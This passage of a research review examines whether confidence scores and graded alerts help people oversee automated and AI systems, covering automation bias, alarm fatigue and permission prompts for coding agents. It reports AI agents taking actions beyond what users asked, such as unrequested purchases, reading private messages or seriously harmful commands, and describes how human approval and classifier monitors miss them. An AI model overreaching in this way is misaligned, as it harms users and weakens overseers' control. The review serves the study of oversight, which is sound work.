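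It is harder to tell from the search experiments whether part of the graded aid's advantage came from a badly placed binary cutoff. The advantage was less certain against the strict binary aid than against the lenient one, which would fit that explanation. But the two binary aids did not differ reliably from each other, and an experiment with 12 people could easily miss a difference of this size.

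The thresholds of a graded aid matter too. In Swanson's (2010) master's thesis, *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems*, people searched groups of irregular shapes, described as cells, for one that was more distorted than the rest. A binary aid gave a verdict every time and was right in 84% of cases. Three graded aids with the same d′ of 2 marked doubtful cases "uncertain", and their verdicts on the rest were right 90%, 94% or 96% of the time. If their thresholds were symmetrical, they gave verdicts in about 80%, 63% and 50% of cases. All of the aids helped, and the graded ones helped more than the binary one, but only as a trend. Swanson also describes an earlier baggage-screening experiment by McCarley in which people were more willing to use a graded aid if it gave verdicts more often. An aid that is nearly always right when it gives a verdict may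 still be of little use if it leaves half of the cases to the overseer.

### Time and practice

Lack of practice is a weak explanation for the dot results. People had 50 practice trials with the aid and then 100 more, with feedback after each one, and still got no clear benefit from the number. In the search experiments, where grading did help, people practised on only 15 or 20 displays in each condition. Awarding points for correct answers also made no clear difference in the dot task.

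It could matter more for the loan specialists, who made just ten decisions with the exact score. The 50% cut beat the score at every stage of the session, so general experience with the task did not remove the cut's advantage. But an hour's session can't show what happens when someone uses the same score every day and finds out which applicants repay. Such a person might learn to trust a score of 55% over their own doubts, although loans take so long to repay that they would learn this slowly.

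## Does showing AI confidence reduce automation bias?

The loan specialists would have made better decisions if they had overruled the AI less often. Automation bias is the opposite problem, in which people follow the system instead of checking for themselves. A confidence score might help people see which outputs to doubt, but it might also lead them to accept errors that have high scores.

### Agreement is not bias

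How often people agree with an AI system doesn't show whether they are biased towards it. Suppose that a system is right in 80 of 100 cases and that two reviewers each accept 80 of its outputs:

| | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Under-reliance | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 20% | 80% |
| Reviewer B | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 5% | 20% |

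Two reviewers can agree with an AI equally often even if one does no better than chance at judging its outputs and the other catches most of its errors. Studies therefore need to report how often reviewers accept wrong outputs and how often they reject right ones, not just overall agreement.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance in this way, leaving out several that measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI, or how often people switched to its answer. Twenty of the 22 used a sequential design, in which people typically answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. This separates mistakes caused by the AI from those people would have made anyway. But it also makes everyone think about the case before seeing the advice, which automation bias leads people to skip, so the design may underestimate the bias.

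To measure the effect of confidence scores, researchers need a comparison group that sees the same advice without them. If people accept outputs marked 90% more often than those marked 60%, the high scores may have raised acceptance, the low scores may have lowered it, or both. The scores may also have had no effect, because systems tend to give easy cases higher scores, and people would accept those outputs anyway.

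Villavicencio and colleagues included such a group in their experiment with medical questions, and none of the three displays they tested led people to accept fewer wrong answers.

### Early studies

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, studied a neural network that helped pilots detect and handle ice on their aircraft. They argued that operators usually know only how reliable a system is overall, which doesn't tell them whether to follow it in a particular case. Their display showed the aid's current confidence and how it had changed over time. A presentation published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, reports that this improved trust calibration (the match between people's trust and the aid's real reliability) compared with giving pilots only the aid's overall reliability. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability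 and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, add that pilots who saw the confidence updates were less likely to follow the aid blindly.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) studied the same question in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* by having people predict incomes with AI assistance. According to Rezaeian and colleagues, confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust, while explanations of the AI's predictions had no significant effect on trust or behaviour. Better-calibrated trust doesn't guarantee that people accept fewer errors, though, because someone may trust an answer marked 90% more than one marked 60% and still accept both.

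Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, compared ways of describing a detector's reliability. Sixty students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target and looked for people in photographs from simulated drones, but could see only one task at a time. An automated detector announced "Danger" or stayed silent, and the students could follow it or switch screens to check the photographs. One group knew how often the detector was right overall. Another knew its predictive values, meaning how often its alerts and its silences were right, and a third knew its hit rate and correct rejection rate. Each student used a weaker detector (a d′ of 1.5) and a stronger one (a d′ of 3).

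| Information given | Silences left unchecked, weaker detector | Silences left unchecked, stronger detector | Alerts obeyed unchecked, weaker detector | Alerts obeyed unchecked, stronger detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | 47% | 80% | 32% | 58% |
| Predictive values | 84% | 91% | 18% | 48% |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | 38% | 60% | 33% | 55% |

With the weaker detector, silence was right 92% of the time and alerts only 54%. Students who knew these predictive values checked far fewer silences than the others, but the groups didn't differ reliably in how they treated alerts. Knowing the values therefore increased unchecked trust in silence, which is how automation bias leads to errors of omission. The added trust did no visible harm here, as all three groups detected threats about equally well, and the students given predictive values did better on the joystick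 task than those given hit rates.

When a detector's silence is right 92% of the time, the best policy is to check every silence or none, depending on how much effort a check takes. Du and colleagues instead treat leaving 92% of silences unchecked as close to ideal, which is probability matching. Their experiment shows which reliability figures are easiest to use. It doesn't show whether a score for each output reduces automation bias, because it had no group without reliability information and its figures described the detector as a whole rather than each case.

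### Low scores and caution

People often take confidence scores at face value, trusting the AI when the score is high and rejecting its answer when the score is low, according to earlier research cited in *Learning to Trust* (2026). Several recent experiments suggest that low scores make people more careful and high scores make them less careful. The evidence is stronger for the effect of low scores.

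Rezaeian and colleagues asked 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians first worked alone, then with advice from an AI system that was right 81% of the time, and then with the system's probability for each diagnosis. In two further stages, the system also marked where it suspected a tumour. The researchers compared advice without a probability to advice whose top probability was below 90% ("low confidence") or at least 90% ("high confidence").

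When the AI showed low confidence, the clinicians' agreement with its advice fell by 0.19 points on a five-point scale. They also trusted it less and took longer. High confidence had no reliable effect on agreement, trust or time. The study can't show that only low scores matter, though, because the estimated rise in agreement at high confidence (0.11 points) was more than half the size of the fall at low confidence. The clinicians may also have found the images on which the AI was unsure harder, and might have slowed down even without seeing a score. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice or tiredness could also have affected the comparison.

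The paper also concludes that high confidence caused over-reliance and made diagnoses less accurate, but the figures behind this claim look doubtful. They show a statistically reliable drop in accuracy of 1.5 percentage points at high confidence, and a drop of 8.7 points at low confidence that was not statistically reliable. For both to be correct, the second estimate would have to be about 30 times less precise than the first, even though both come from the same clinicians. Some of the numbers may have been swapped. Even a real drop in accuracy wouldn't show whether the clinicians accepted more wrong diagnoses or rejected more right ones.

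Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, reported acceptance of right and wrong outputs separately. They gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with an AI verdict of true or false, the AI's certainty as a percentage, and two documents that participants could click to open. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong, and the wrong verdicts had high certainty (above 50%) as often as the right ones.

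| Verdicts | Share that people used |
|---|---|
| Right | 73% |
| Wrong | 36% |
| High certainty | 63% |
| Low certainty | 47% |

People opted for more research about 16 percentage points more often when the certainty figure was low, which fits the idea that low scores prompt scrutiny. But certainty was unrelated to correctness in this experiment, so it can't explain why people used twice as many right verdicts as wrong ones. The documents probably explain this, since nearly two thirds of participants opened both of them for every claim, and people said they used this evidence in 68% of decisions, compared with 31% for the certainty figure. Because everyone saw a certainty figure, the experiment can't show whether adding one reduced over-reliance.

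Agreement between two AI systems can act as an informal confidence signal. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from two systems. Teams that began with the right answer switched to a wrong one only 1.7% of the time, but did so over 10% of the time when both systems gave the same wrong answer. Teams that began with a wrong answer switched to the right one 82% of the time when both systems gave it, compared with 45% when only one did. A high confidence score might similarly sway people towards an answer whether or not it is right.

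Checking an AI model's answer more carefully doesn't always reveal an error. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told people that a model was right most of the time but not always. After researching its answers online, people became more confident in them, even in the wrong ones. The model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and the researchers didn't display its confidence, but the result suggests a limit to what a low confidence score can achieve, because a person who responds to it by searching for support for the answer may become more convinced of an error. In another experiment with 192 people, reading the model's arguments for both possible answers improved people's accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall.

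### Confident accusations

One experiment seems to contradict the idea that people defer to high confidence. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people whether personal stories were true. Each story came with a fictitious AI's verdict on a slider from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and people answered on an identical slider. The more confidently the AI called a story a lie, the further people's answers were from the AI's.

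However, the distance between a person's answer and the AI's position on a slider is a poor measure of rejection. Suppose someone always moves 60% of the way from the midpoint to the AI's position. If the AI is at −5, this person answers −3, a distance of 2. If the AI is at −45, they answer −27, a distance of 18. The second distance is nine times greater, yet the person accepts both accusations and is much more certain of the second.

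People treated accusations differently from verdicts of truth, and scale arithmetic can't explain the difference. When the AI said "lie", people placed the story an average of 19 points closer to "true" than the AI did. When it said "true", they placed the story only 5 points closer to "lie" on average, and this gap didn't grow reliably with the AI's confidence. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty by default and are reluctant to call someone a liar. An overseer's response to a confident output may therefore depend on what accepting it would mean, as well as on the score.

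The people who saw verdicts from an AI that was right 89% of the time reached an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the AI alone. They gave its verdicts too little weight. Its confidence levels could not have helped them tell which verdicts were right, because the researchers had assigned those levels at random. Anyone who ignored the confidence levels and followed every verdict would have reached an AUROC of 0.89.

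### Certainty in words

Language models can express confidence in words such as "I think" or "I'm certain". *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) studied how people respond to this wording. The researchers tested 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, in both that language and English. Participants saw difficult geography questions, each with only the opening words of an AI answer, and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves.

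People relied less on hedged answers, but they relied more on answers with no expression of confidence than on answers that sounded certain. They seem to read a plain answer from a language model as a confident one. Adding hedges to doubtful answers could therefore reduce over-reliance, while adding "I'm certain" to the others might make little difference.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) gives more evidence that a plain answer can make people too sure. In its experiment, people could answer a question or say they didn't know. When they were given AI advice that was usually wrong, they said "I don't know" less often and felt more confident. When no money was at stake, they answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer of them right. Paying people for accuracy reduced the effect, but a large part of it remained. The paper suggests that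 a fluent answer lowers people's threshold for deciding they know enough to answer.

Wording can only help if it separates right answers from wrong ones. Rathi and colleagues measured how often models were wrong when they sounded certain, and multiplied this by how often people relied on certain-sounding answers. The results for GPT-4o were:

| Language | Certain-sounding answers that people relied on | Certain-sounding answers that were wrong | Estimated share both wrong and relied on |
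|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7.5% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 8.7% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 11.7% |

In English, people would rely on about 7 or 8 wrong answers out of every 100 that sound certain. With Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, the figure was 25. These estimates assume that people accept wrong answers as readily as right ones. That was reasonable in this task because people couldn't see the answers, but someone who reads a full answer may notice a mistake. The error rates also came from exam questions rather than geography trivia, and current models would make fewer errors on both.

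The Japanese results show why designers can't simply translate confidence wording. GPT-4o hedged more often in Japanese than in English, but people also relied more on hedged answers in Japanese. They may have read the hedges as ordinary politeness, which would make the hedges a weaker warning.

### Effects on people's own confidence

A confidence score can also change how sure people are of their own judgment. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, education and occupation. Participants judged 40 profiles alone, 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone, and said how sure they were each time. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was 80%. Participants were right about 64% of the time without it.

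While people worked with the AI, their average confidence in their own predictions moved closer to the AI's, and it stayed closer after the AI was gone. The change was smaller for people who learned after each profile whether they had been right, and had no statistically reliable effect on the final stage for them. Most participants had been overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its level made their overconfidence worse. At the start, more confident people were slightly more accurate, but this link disappeared once they began working with the AI.

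Greater confidence in one's own judgment does not necessarily increase automation bias, because it is also a reason to reject advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a reasoning task in which people adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least sure of their own and 36% of the time when they were most sure. Li and colleagues found a similar tendency among the 90 participants who used the AI as an adviser. Those whose confidence was further from their real accuracy rejected more correct advice but were misled by wrong advice less often.

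A score that raises people's confidence in themselves might therefore reduce over-reliance by making them reject more outputs, both wrong and right, without getting any better at telling them apart. The experiment can't show how much the displayed scores contributed, because everyone who worked with the AI saw its confidence.

### How many errors carry high confidence?

If people accept more outputs at high confidence and fewer at low confidence, the effect on over-reliance depends on where the errors are. Let h be the share of wrong outputs that carry high confidence. The share of wrong outputs that people accept is then:

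over-reliance = h × (acceptance at high confidence) + (1 − h) × (acceptance at low confidence)

Suppose that people accept 50% of wrong outputs when they see no confidence score. With a score, they accept 60% of the wrong outputs marked high and 30% of those marked low. Showing the score then reduces over-reliance only if fewer than two thirds of the wrong outputs are marked high. At exactly two thirds, people accept 2/3 × 60% + 1/3 × 30% = 50% of wrong outputs, the same as with no score.

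Confidence scores also affect how often people reject correct outputs. Suppose people reject 20% of correct outputs when no score is shown, 10% when the score is high and 40% when it is low. The table below shows the results if the AI is correct in 80 of 100 cases. Its last column counts each accepted error as five times as harmful as a rejected correct output.

| Right outputs marked high | Wrong outputs marked high | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected | All errors | Weighted total |
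|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score shown | No score shown | 10.0 | 16.0 | 26.0 | 66.0 |
| 80% | 20% | 7.2 | 12.8 | 20.0 | 48.8 |
| 80% | 50% | 9.0 | 12.8 | 21.8 | 57.8 |
| 80% | 80% | 10.8 | 12.8 | 23.6 | 66.8 |
| 95% | 90% | 11.4 | 9.2 | 20.6 | 66.2 |

The system in the last row marks nearly everything as high confidence, including 18 of its 20 errors. People who use it make almost as few errors overall as those with the best signal, because they reject fewer correct outputs. However, they accept more wrong outputs than they would without a score, and the weighted total is no better. The display would therefore look successful in a study that measured only accuracy.

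The result also depends on how people treat outputs without a score. If they accept plain answers as readily as confident ones, as in the language experiment, over-reliance without a score would be 60% rather than 50%. Showing confidence could then never increase over-reliance, and every low score on a wrong output would reduce it. Even the system in the last row would then lower the number of accepted errors from 12 to 11.4. Designers need an experiment with a no-score group to know which of these situations applies.

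### The legal duty in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers stay aware of their possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias. This applies particularly to systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard or override it. The article doesn't require a confidence score or set a maximum rate of over-reliance. A score could help overseers interpret an output, but a provider would still need to test whether it leads them to accept fewer errors.

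These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and migration. The date is 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

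## Does grading relieve alarm fatigue?

Alarm fatigue leads people to dismiss too much from a system, including alerts that are right, whereas automation bias leads them to accept too much. Alarm fatigue builds up over time, so laboratory sessions of an hour or two can't show much of it. Better evidence comes from hospitals, air traffic control and software teams, where people work with the same alerts for months or years.

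### How fatigue builds up

Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 mammograms, 5 of which show a cancer, and software places about 500 marks on suspicious spots. Even if the software marks all 5 cancers, only about one mark in 100 is right, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 1%. At ten seconds per mark, checking them adds more than 80 minutes of work, or about 17 minutes per cancer. A radiologist who ignored every mark would be right 99 times in 100 and would finish sooner, so radiologists learn from daily experience to dismiss them. Radiologists have reportedly acted on only about 30% of the marks that correctly pointed to a cancer.

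Some of those dismissals may have had nothing to do with fatigue. When a mark has a 1% chance of being right, a careful reader needs strong evidence from the image before acting on it, and some cancers look harmless.

Researchers saw early on that grading might keep radiologists from dismissing correct marks. Ridley's *Classification offers help for dismissed true-positive CAD marks* reports a 2005 conference talk in which Shalom Buchbinder of Staten Island University Hospital argued for two tiers of marks, to show radiologists how suspicious the software rated each finding. The low base rate limits how much grading can help. If a top tier of 50 of the 500 marks held 3 of the 5 cancers, its PPV would be 6% instead of 1%, but 47 of its marks would still be wrong. The other 450 marks would have a PPV of about 0.4%, and someone would have to decide whether to look at them at all.

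Unreliable alerts also take attention away from other work. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2012), in *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, gave people three tasks in a flight simulation and an alarm for one of them. The alarm's reliability ranged from 69% to 94% across groups. Even the least reliable alarm improved performance on its own task, but the people who used it put more effort into dividing their attention and did worse on another task. Measuring only responses to the alarm would not have revealed this decline.

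### Controllers who kept responding

Frequent false alerts don't always lead people to ignore true ones. Air traffic controllers receive a conflict alert when a computer predicts that two aircraft will come too close together. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five facilities and found that 47% were false. They did not find that controllers at the facilities with the most false alerts missed more true alerts or responded later, or that aircraft came too close more often there.

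The most likely explanation is that controllers were not depending on the alerts. They watch the traffic constantly and often acted before an alert went off. Checking an alert may also have taken little effort, because they already had the aircraft in view. The alerts were also right about half the time, which makes them far more informative than the mammography marks. But the study compared only five facilities, so it could have missed a moderate cry-wolf effect.

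Other air traffic alerts are much less reliable. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in US en-route centres were nuisance alerts. They based this partly on how often controllers responded, so the estimate can't also test whether controllers ignored true alerts. In West African upper airspace, experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts to be false, a PPV below 1%, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024). However, those alerts came only about once a day. The results from the five US facilities may not apply to alerts that are almost never right, or to work that produces hundreds of alerts per shift.

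Grading can reduce the number of alerts people receive, leave it unchanged, or increase it. A designer may drop the lowest level or let a machine handle it, so people get fewer alerts. The system may send the same alerts but mark the important ones. Or it may send more, because adding a mild warning seems to do little harm. In the systems studied so far, sending fewer alerts has clearly reduced interruptions. Marking the important ones has had mixed results, and there are signs that low levels add many alerts that people don't use.

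### Drug alerts sorted by severity

Hospital prescribing software warns a doctor when a new drug may interact badly with another one the patient takes. Many hospitals sort these warnings into tiers by the severity of the possible harm, not its likelihood. The tiers can therefore be used to test whether people respond differently to different levels of warning, but they provide only indirect evidence about confidence signals.

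The best-known result in favour of tiers comes from *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009). It compared alert records from two hospitals, only one of which displayed the alerts in tiers. According to *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*, clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the other.

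A rate of exactly 100% calls for some caution, because a hospital would also see it if its software simply refused the most dangerous orders. Tiers often differ in how hard they are to override as well as in how they look. At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, for example, doctors had to enter a password to override interaction alerts (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015, *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*). Paterno and colleagues compared only two hospitals, so any other difference between them could have contributed to the gap.

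Later records show that doctors can also ignore top-tier alerts. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 "very severe" alerts at a large teaching hospital. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined all 7,098 interaction alerts for inpatients at a Saudi hospital.

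| Hospital | Alerts | Accepted | Overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| US comparison, with tiers | Most severe | 100% | 0% |
| US comparison, without tiers | Most severe | 34% | 66% |
| Teaching hospital, 2019–2021 | Very severe | 12% | 88% |
| Saudi hospital, 2020 | All | 8% | 92% |

The teaching hospital's alerts were rated severe but were seldom relevant to the patient. The software checked for interactions over too long a period and didn't account for individual test results, such as heart rhythm measurements. One combination of two kinds of blood thinner set off half of the alerts. Pharmacists who reviewed overridden alerts recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. Doctors accepted 79% of those recommendations, compared with 12% of the original alerts. A message from a colleague may be more persuasive than a pop-up, but the pharmacists had also removed nearly all of the irrelevant cases.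 Severity tiers can't remove such cases, because a potentially deadly interaction stays in the top tier however unlikely it is in a particular patient.

Override rates also exaggerate how often doctors ignore a warning. Doctors at the Saudi hospital most often said they overrode an alert because they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27%) as recommended. Some may have picked these reasons only to close the window, but others will have followed the advice without cancelling the drug. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found that doctors overrode between 56% and 96% of drug-interaction alerts. Expert reviewers judged from none to 95% of those overrides appropriate.

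Outside hospitals, tiers seem to matter less. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes a study of electronic prescribing in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than moderate or low ones. They were particularly likely to override an alert about a drug that the patient had already taken. In such cases the doctor may know that the patient tolerated the drug, which the severity label doesn't take into account.

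### Security alerts ranked by AI

Analysts in a security operations centre sort through alerts about possible attacks on an organization's computers, and they usually receive more than they have time to investigate. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on AI tools for this work, describes a shift from filtering alerts out to ranking them, so that analysts cover as many real threats as possible in the time they have. It cites earlier reviews that found ranking by severity alone inadequate, which fits the experience with drug alerts.

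Most of the studies in the survey measured how accurately the AI classified alerts, which doesn't show whether analysts caught more attacks or got less tired. Graded confidence is even less well tested. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) studied it only in simulation and left a planned experiment with 40 people for later.

Another way to reduce the burden is to make each alert easier to check. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant introduced at a working security centre. Its developers had watched analysts collect the same kinds of evidence from several systems for each alert. During a four-month trial, experienced analysts could use the assistant on any alert they chose, and they still made the final decision. An assistant like this reduces only the effort each alert takes to check, and leaves the number and PPV of the alerts unchanged.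 Under the checking rule given earlier, less effort per check also makes it worthwhile to check more of the doubtful cases.

### People who approve AI agents' actions

AI agents often ask for permission before running commands, editing files or using other software. A permission prompt works like a binary alert, and approving the action amounts to dismissing it. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, accepted 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

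Approving 97% of prompts doesn't prove fatigue, since a perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the commands were harmless. Anthropic therefore tested whether people notice a bad one. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, and partway through each session one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Anthropic also gave the same commands to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block an action. The full breakdown follows from the published totals:

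| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 14% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. As a second check after the classifier, the testers would have stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that it let through.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Their attention evidently declined, but fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure, because they let through more than 80% of the commands near the start. They may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work, or may not have understood the commands. They also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and Anthropic published the result to justify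 replacing the prompts, so the catch rate among careful users could well be higher.

Reviews of finished code show a slower change. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of the reviewers' experience to 42.4% in the last, while comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general.

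Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality, and developers updated all four main agents during the period. Better code would also raise approvals and give reviewers less to comment on. The reviewers who became more approving were mostly the ones who commented less, which could happen under either explanation. At the end of the period, reviewers were still withholding approval from more than half of the submissions.

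Experienced users of agents seem to shift from approving each step towards watching the work and stepping in. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The figures don't measure whether they interrupted at the right moments.

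People can also be careful about one part of the work and careless about another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than the others, so more warnings about the risks would probably not help much.

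Some users turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents with agents that handle files. In 80 reports, the agent's actions had gone through automatically, often because the user would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, some of them among those 80, the approval prompts showed the command but not its effect on the files. A clear statement of the risk might have helped users who saw these prompts, though a confidence level can't help those who see no prompts.

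### Fewer prompts

Designers of agents have responded by sorting actions into tiers by risk and asking users to approve fewer of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this scheme in OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, which asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused the riskiest tasks. In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reported that no product it surveyed yet screened each action by risk, although only this approach promised both few interruptions and high security. Three months later, Anthropic announced that a related design would become the default for many users of Claude Code.

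In this design, called auto mode, edits inside the user's project and actions that can't change anything run immediately. Everything else goes to the classifier. A quick first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first flagged. On Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The two stages together flagged 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones.

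If 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous and a person had to review every flag, the first stage alone would raise about 860 flags, 9 of them true, for a PPV of 1%, the same as the mammography marks. Both stages together would raise about 48 flags, 8 of them true, for a PPV of 17%. Adding the second stage would spare the reviewer more than 800 interruptions but miss about one more dangerous action. In practice, auto mode interrupts people even less often, because the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed after a block. It falls back on manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

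Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The classifier may not explain the whole difference, because people who chose auto mode may have differed in their work or experience from those who used manual approval.

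These results show that a machine can take over most of the prompts, but not that people pay more attention to the ones that remain. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve every action. A second was asked about only the 10 that an AI model flagged as doubtful, including all 7 that overreached. The third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

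| Design | Prompts per person | Share of prompts that were overreach | Overreach approved when asked | Overreach blocked in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | 18 | 39% | 40% | 60% |
| Ask when a model has doubts | 10 | 70% | 46% | 54% |
| Follow the user's own rules | 10.9 | 52% | 67% | 40% |

The model's filtering raised the PPV of the prompts from 39% to 70%, yet people blocked no more overreach than when every action needed their approval. People who set their own rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions that came up. Some may have felt that setting the rules had already dealt with the risk.

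This is weak evidence against the idea that fewer prompts relieve fatigue, because people spent only about two minutes on their decisions and had little time to tire. Many may also have welcomed the extra actions, since between 84% and 100% of those asked, depending on the group, let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. But the experiment shows that a higher PPV doesn't automatically make people more critical, at least when nobody tells them about it.

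Real users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of its individual commands. People may find a plan easier to judge than a command, or they may reject plans mostly because they want something different rather than because they have spotted a danger.

### When a low level adds alerts

A designer whose system can only interrupt or stay silent has a reason to leave out weak alerts. A yellow level weakens that reason, since a mild warning seems to do little harm and protects the designer from blame for missing something. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) is a before-and-after study of an urban medical centre that stopped showing drug-interaction alerts of intermediate severity. The share of drug orders that set off at least one alert of any kind fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. Intermediate interactions had apparently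 been putting alerts on almost one order in ten, in a system where doctors accepted only 5.3% of alerts. The drop doesn't show whether any patient was harmed by an interaction that no longer raised an alert.

Warnings about AI answers can multiply in the same way. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings about roughly a dozen kinds of problem, shown alongside a chatbot's answers. Users who rated the warnings found 80% of those about overconfidence helpful, but only 42% of those about the chatbot presenting itself as human-like. Most conversations continued without an explicit response to the warning, and people did not scrutinize the answers significantly more.

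Whether extra low-level alerts are worth having depends on what they do to the response at the top:

net gain = (true low-level alerts × share answered) − (true top-level alerts × drop in the share answered)

In Bustamante and Bliss's engine-alarm experiment, students answered about a quarter of the 4 true alerts at the low (yellow) level, so that level helped them catch about one more malfunction. They answered 96% of the 14 true alerts at the top level. If months of low-level warnings reduced that figure to 89%, the students would miss one more malfunction at the top level, cancelling the gain. Laboratory studies found that people mostly neglect low-level warnings, but the sessions were too short to show whether this neglect spreads to higher levels.

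*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes a similar point by modeling a reviewer who tires. In the model, a system that refers 500 actions a day to a person can produce worse outcomes than one that refers five. The study used real agent actions but simulated the fatigue. It also found that people disagree about what belongs in a low tier. Reviewers' risk judgments of 125 agent actions agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Any fixed boundary between tiers will therefore produce alerts that some overseers consider pointless.

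A low-level alert adds less to the user's load if it doesn't interrupt them. In auto mode, for example, edits inside the user's project run without a prompt, and the user can review them later in version control.

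## How well must the signal separate right outputs from wrong ones?

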